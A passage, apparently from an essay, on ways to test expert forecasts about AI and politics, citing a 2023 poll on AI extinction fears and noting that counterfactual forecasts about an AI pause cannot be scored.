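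It would probably take longer in practice, because a single election can decide ten of the questions. The organisers could include questions about Britain, the European Union, India and other places whose politics are less closely linked. They could also ask each expert to guess her colleagues' anonymous forecasts. Rethink Priorities tried something like this in its 2023 poll. About 9% of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within ten years, but on average they guessed that 18% of others thought so. People might have been hiding their own fears or just overestimating other people's, and the organisers could tell which by collecting both anonymous and named forecasts, which the poll didn't do.

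If the two sets of forecasts matched, fear of exposure would be a poor explanation for mistakes on those questions. But the experts might still never have thought about some other question because everyone around them avoided it. To find such questions, the organisers could let participants suggest them anonymously and include the most popular ones in the next round.

Some of the most important advice would remain untestable. Experts could forecast how many people AI-assisted attacks would kill in 2030 if Congress passed a pause in 2027, and how many if it didn't. The organisers could score only the forecast for whichever of these happened.
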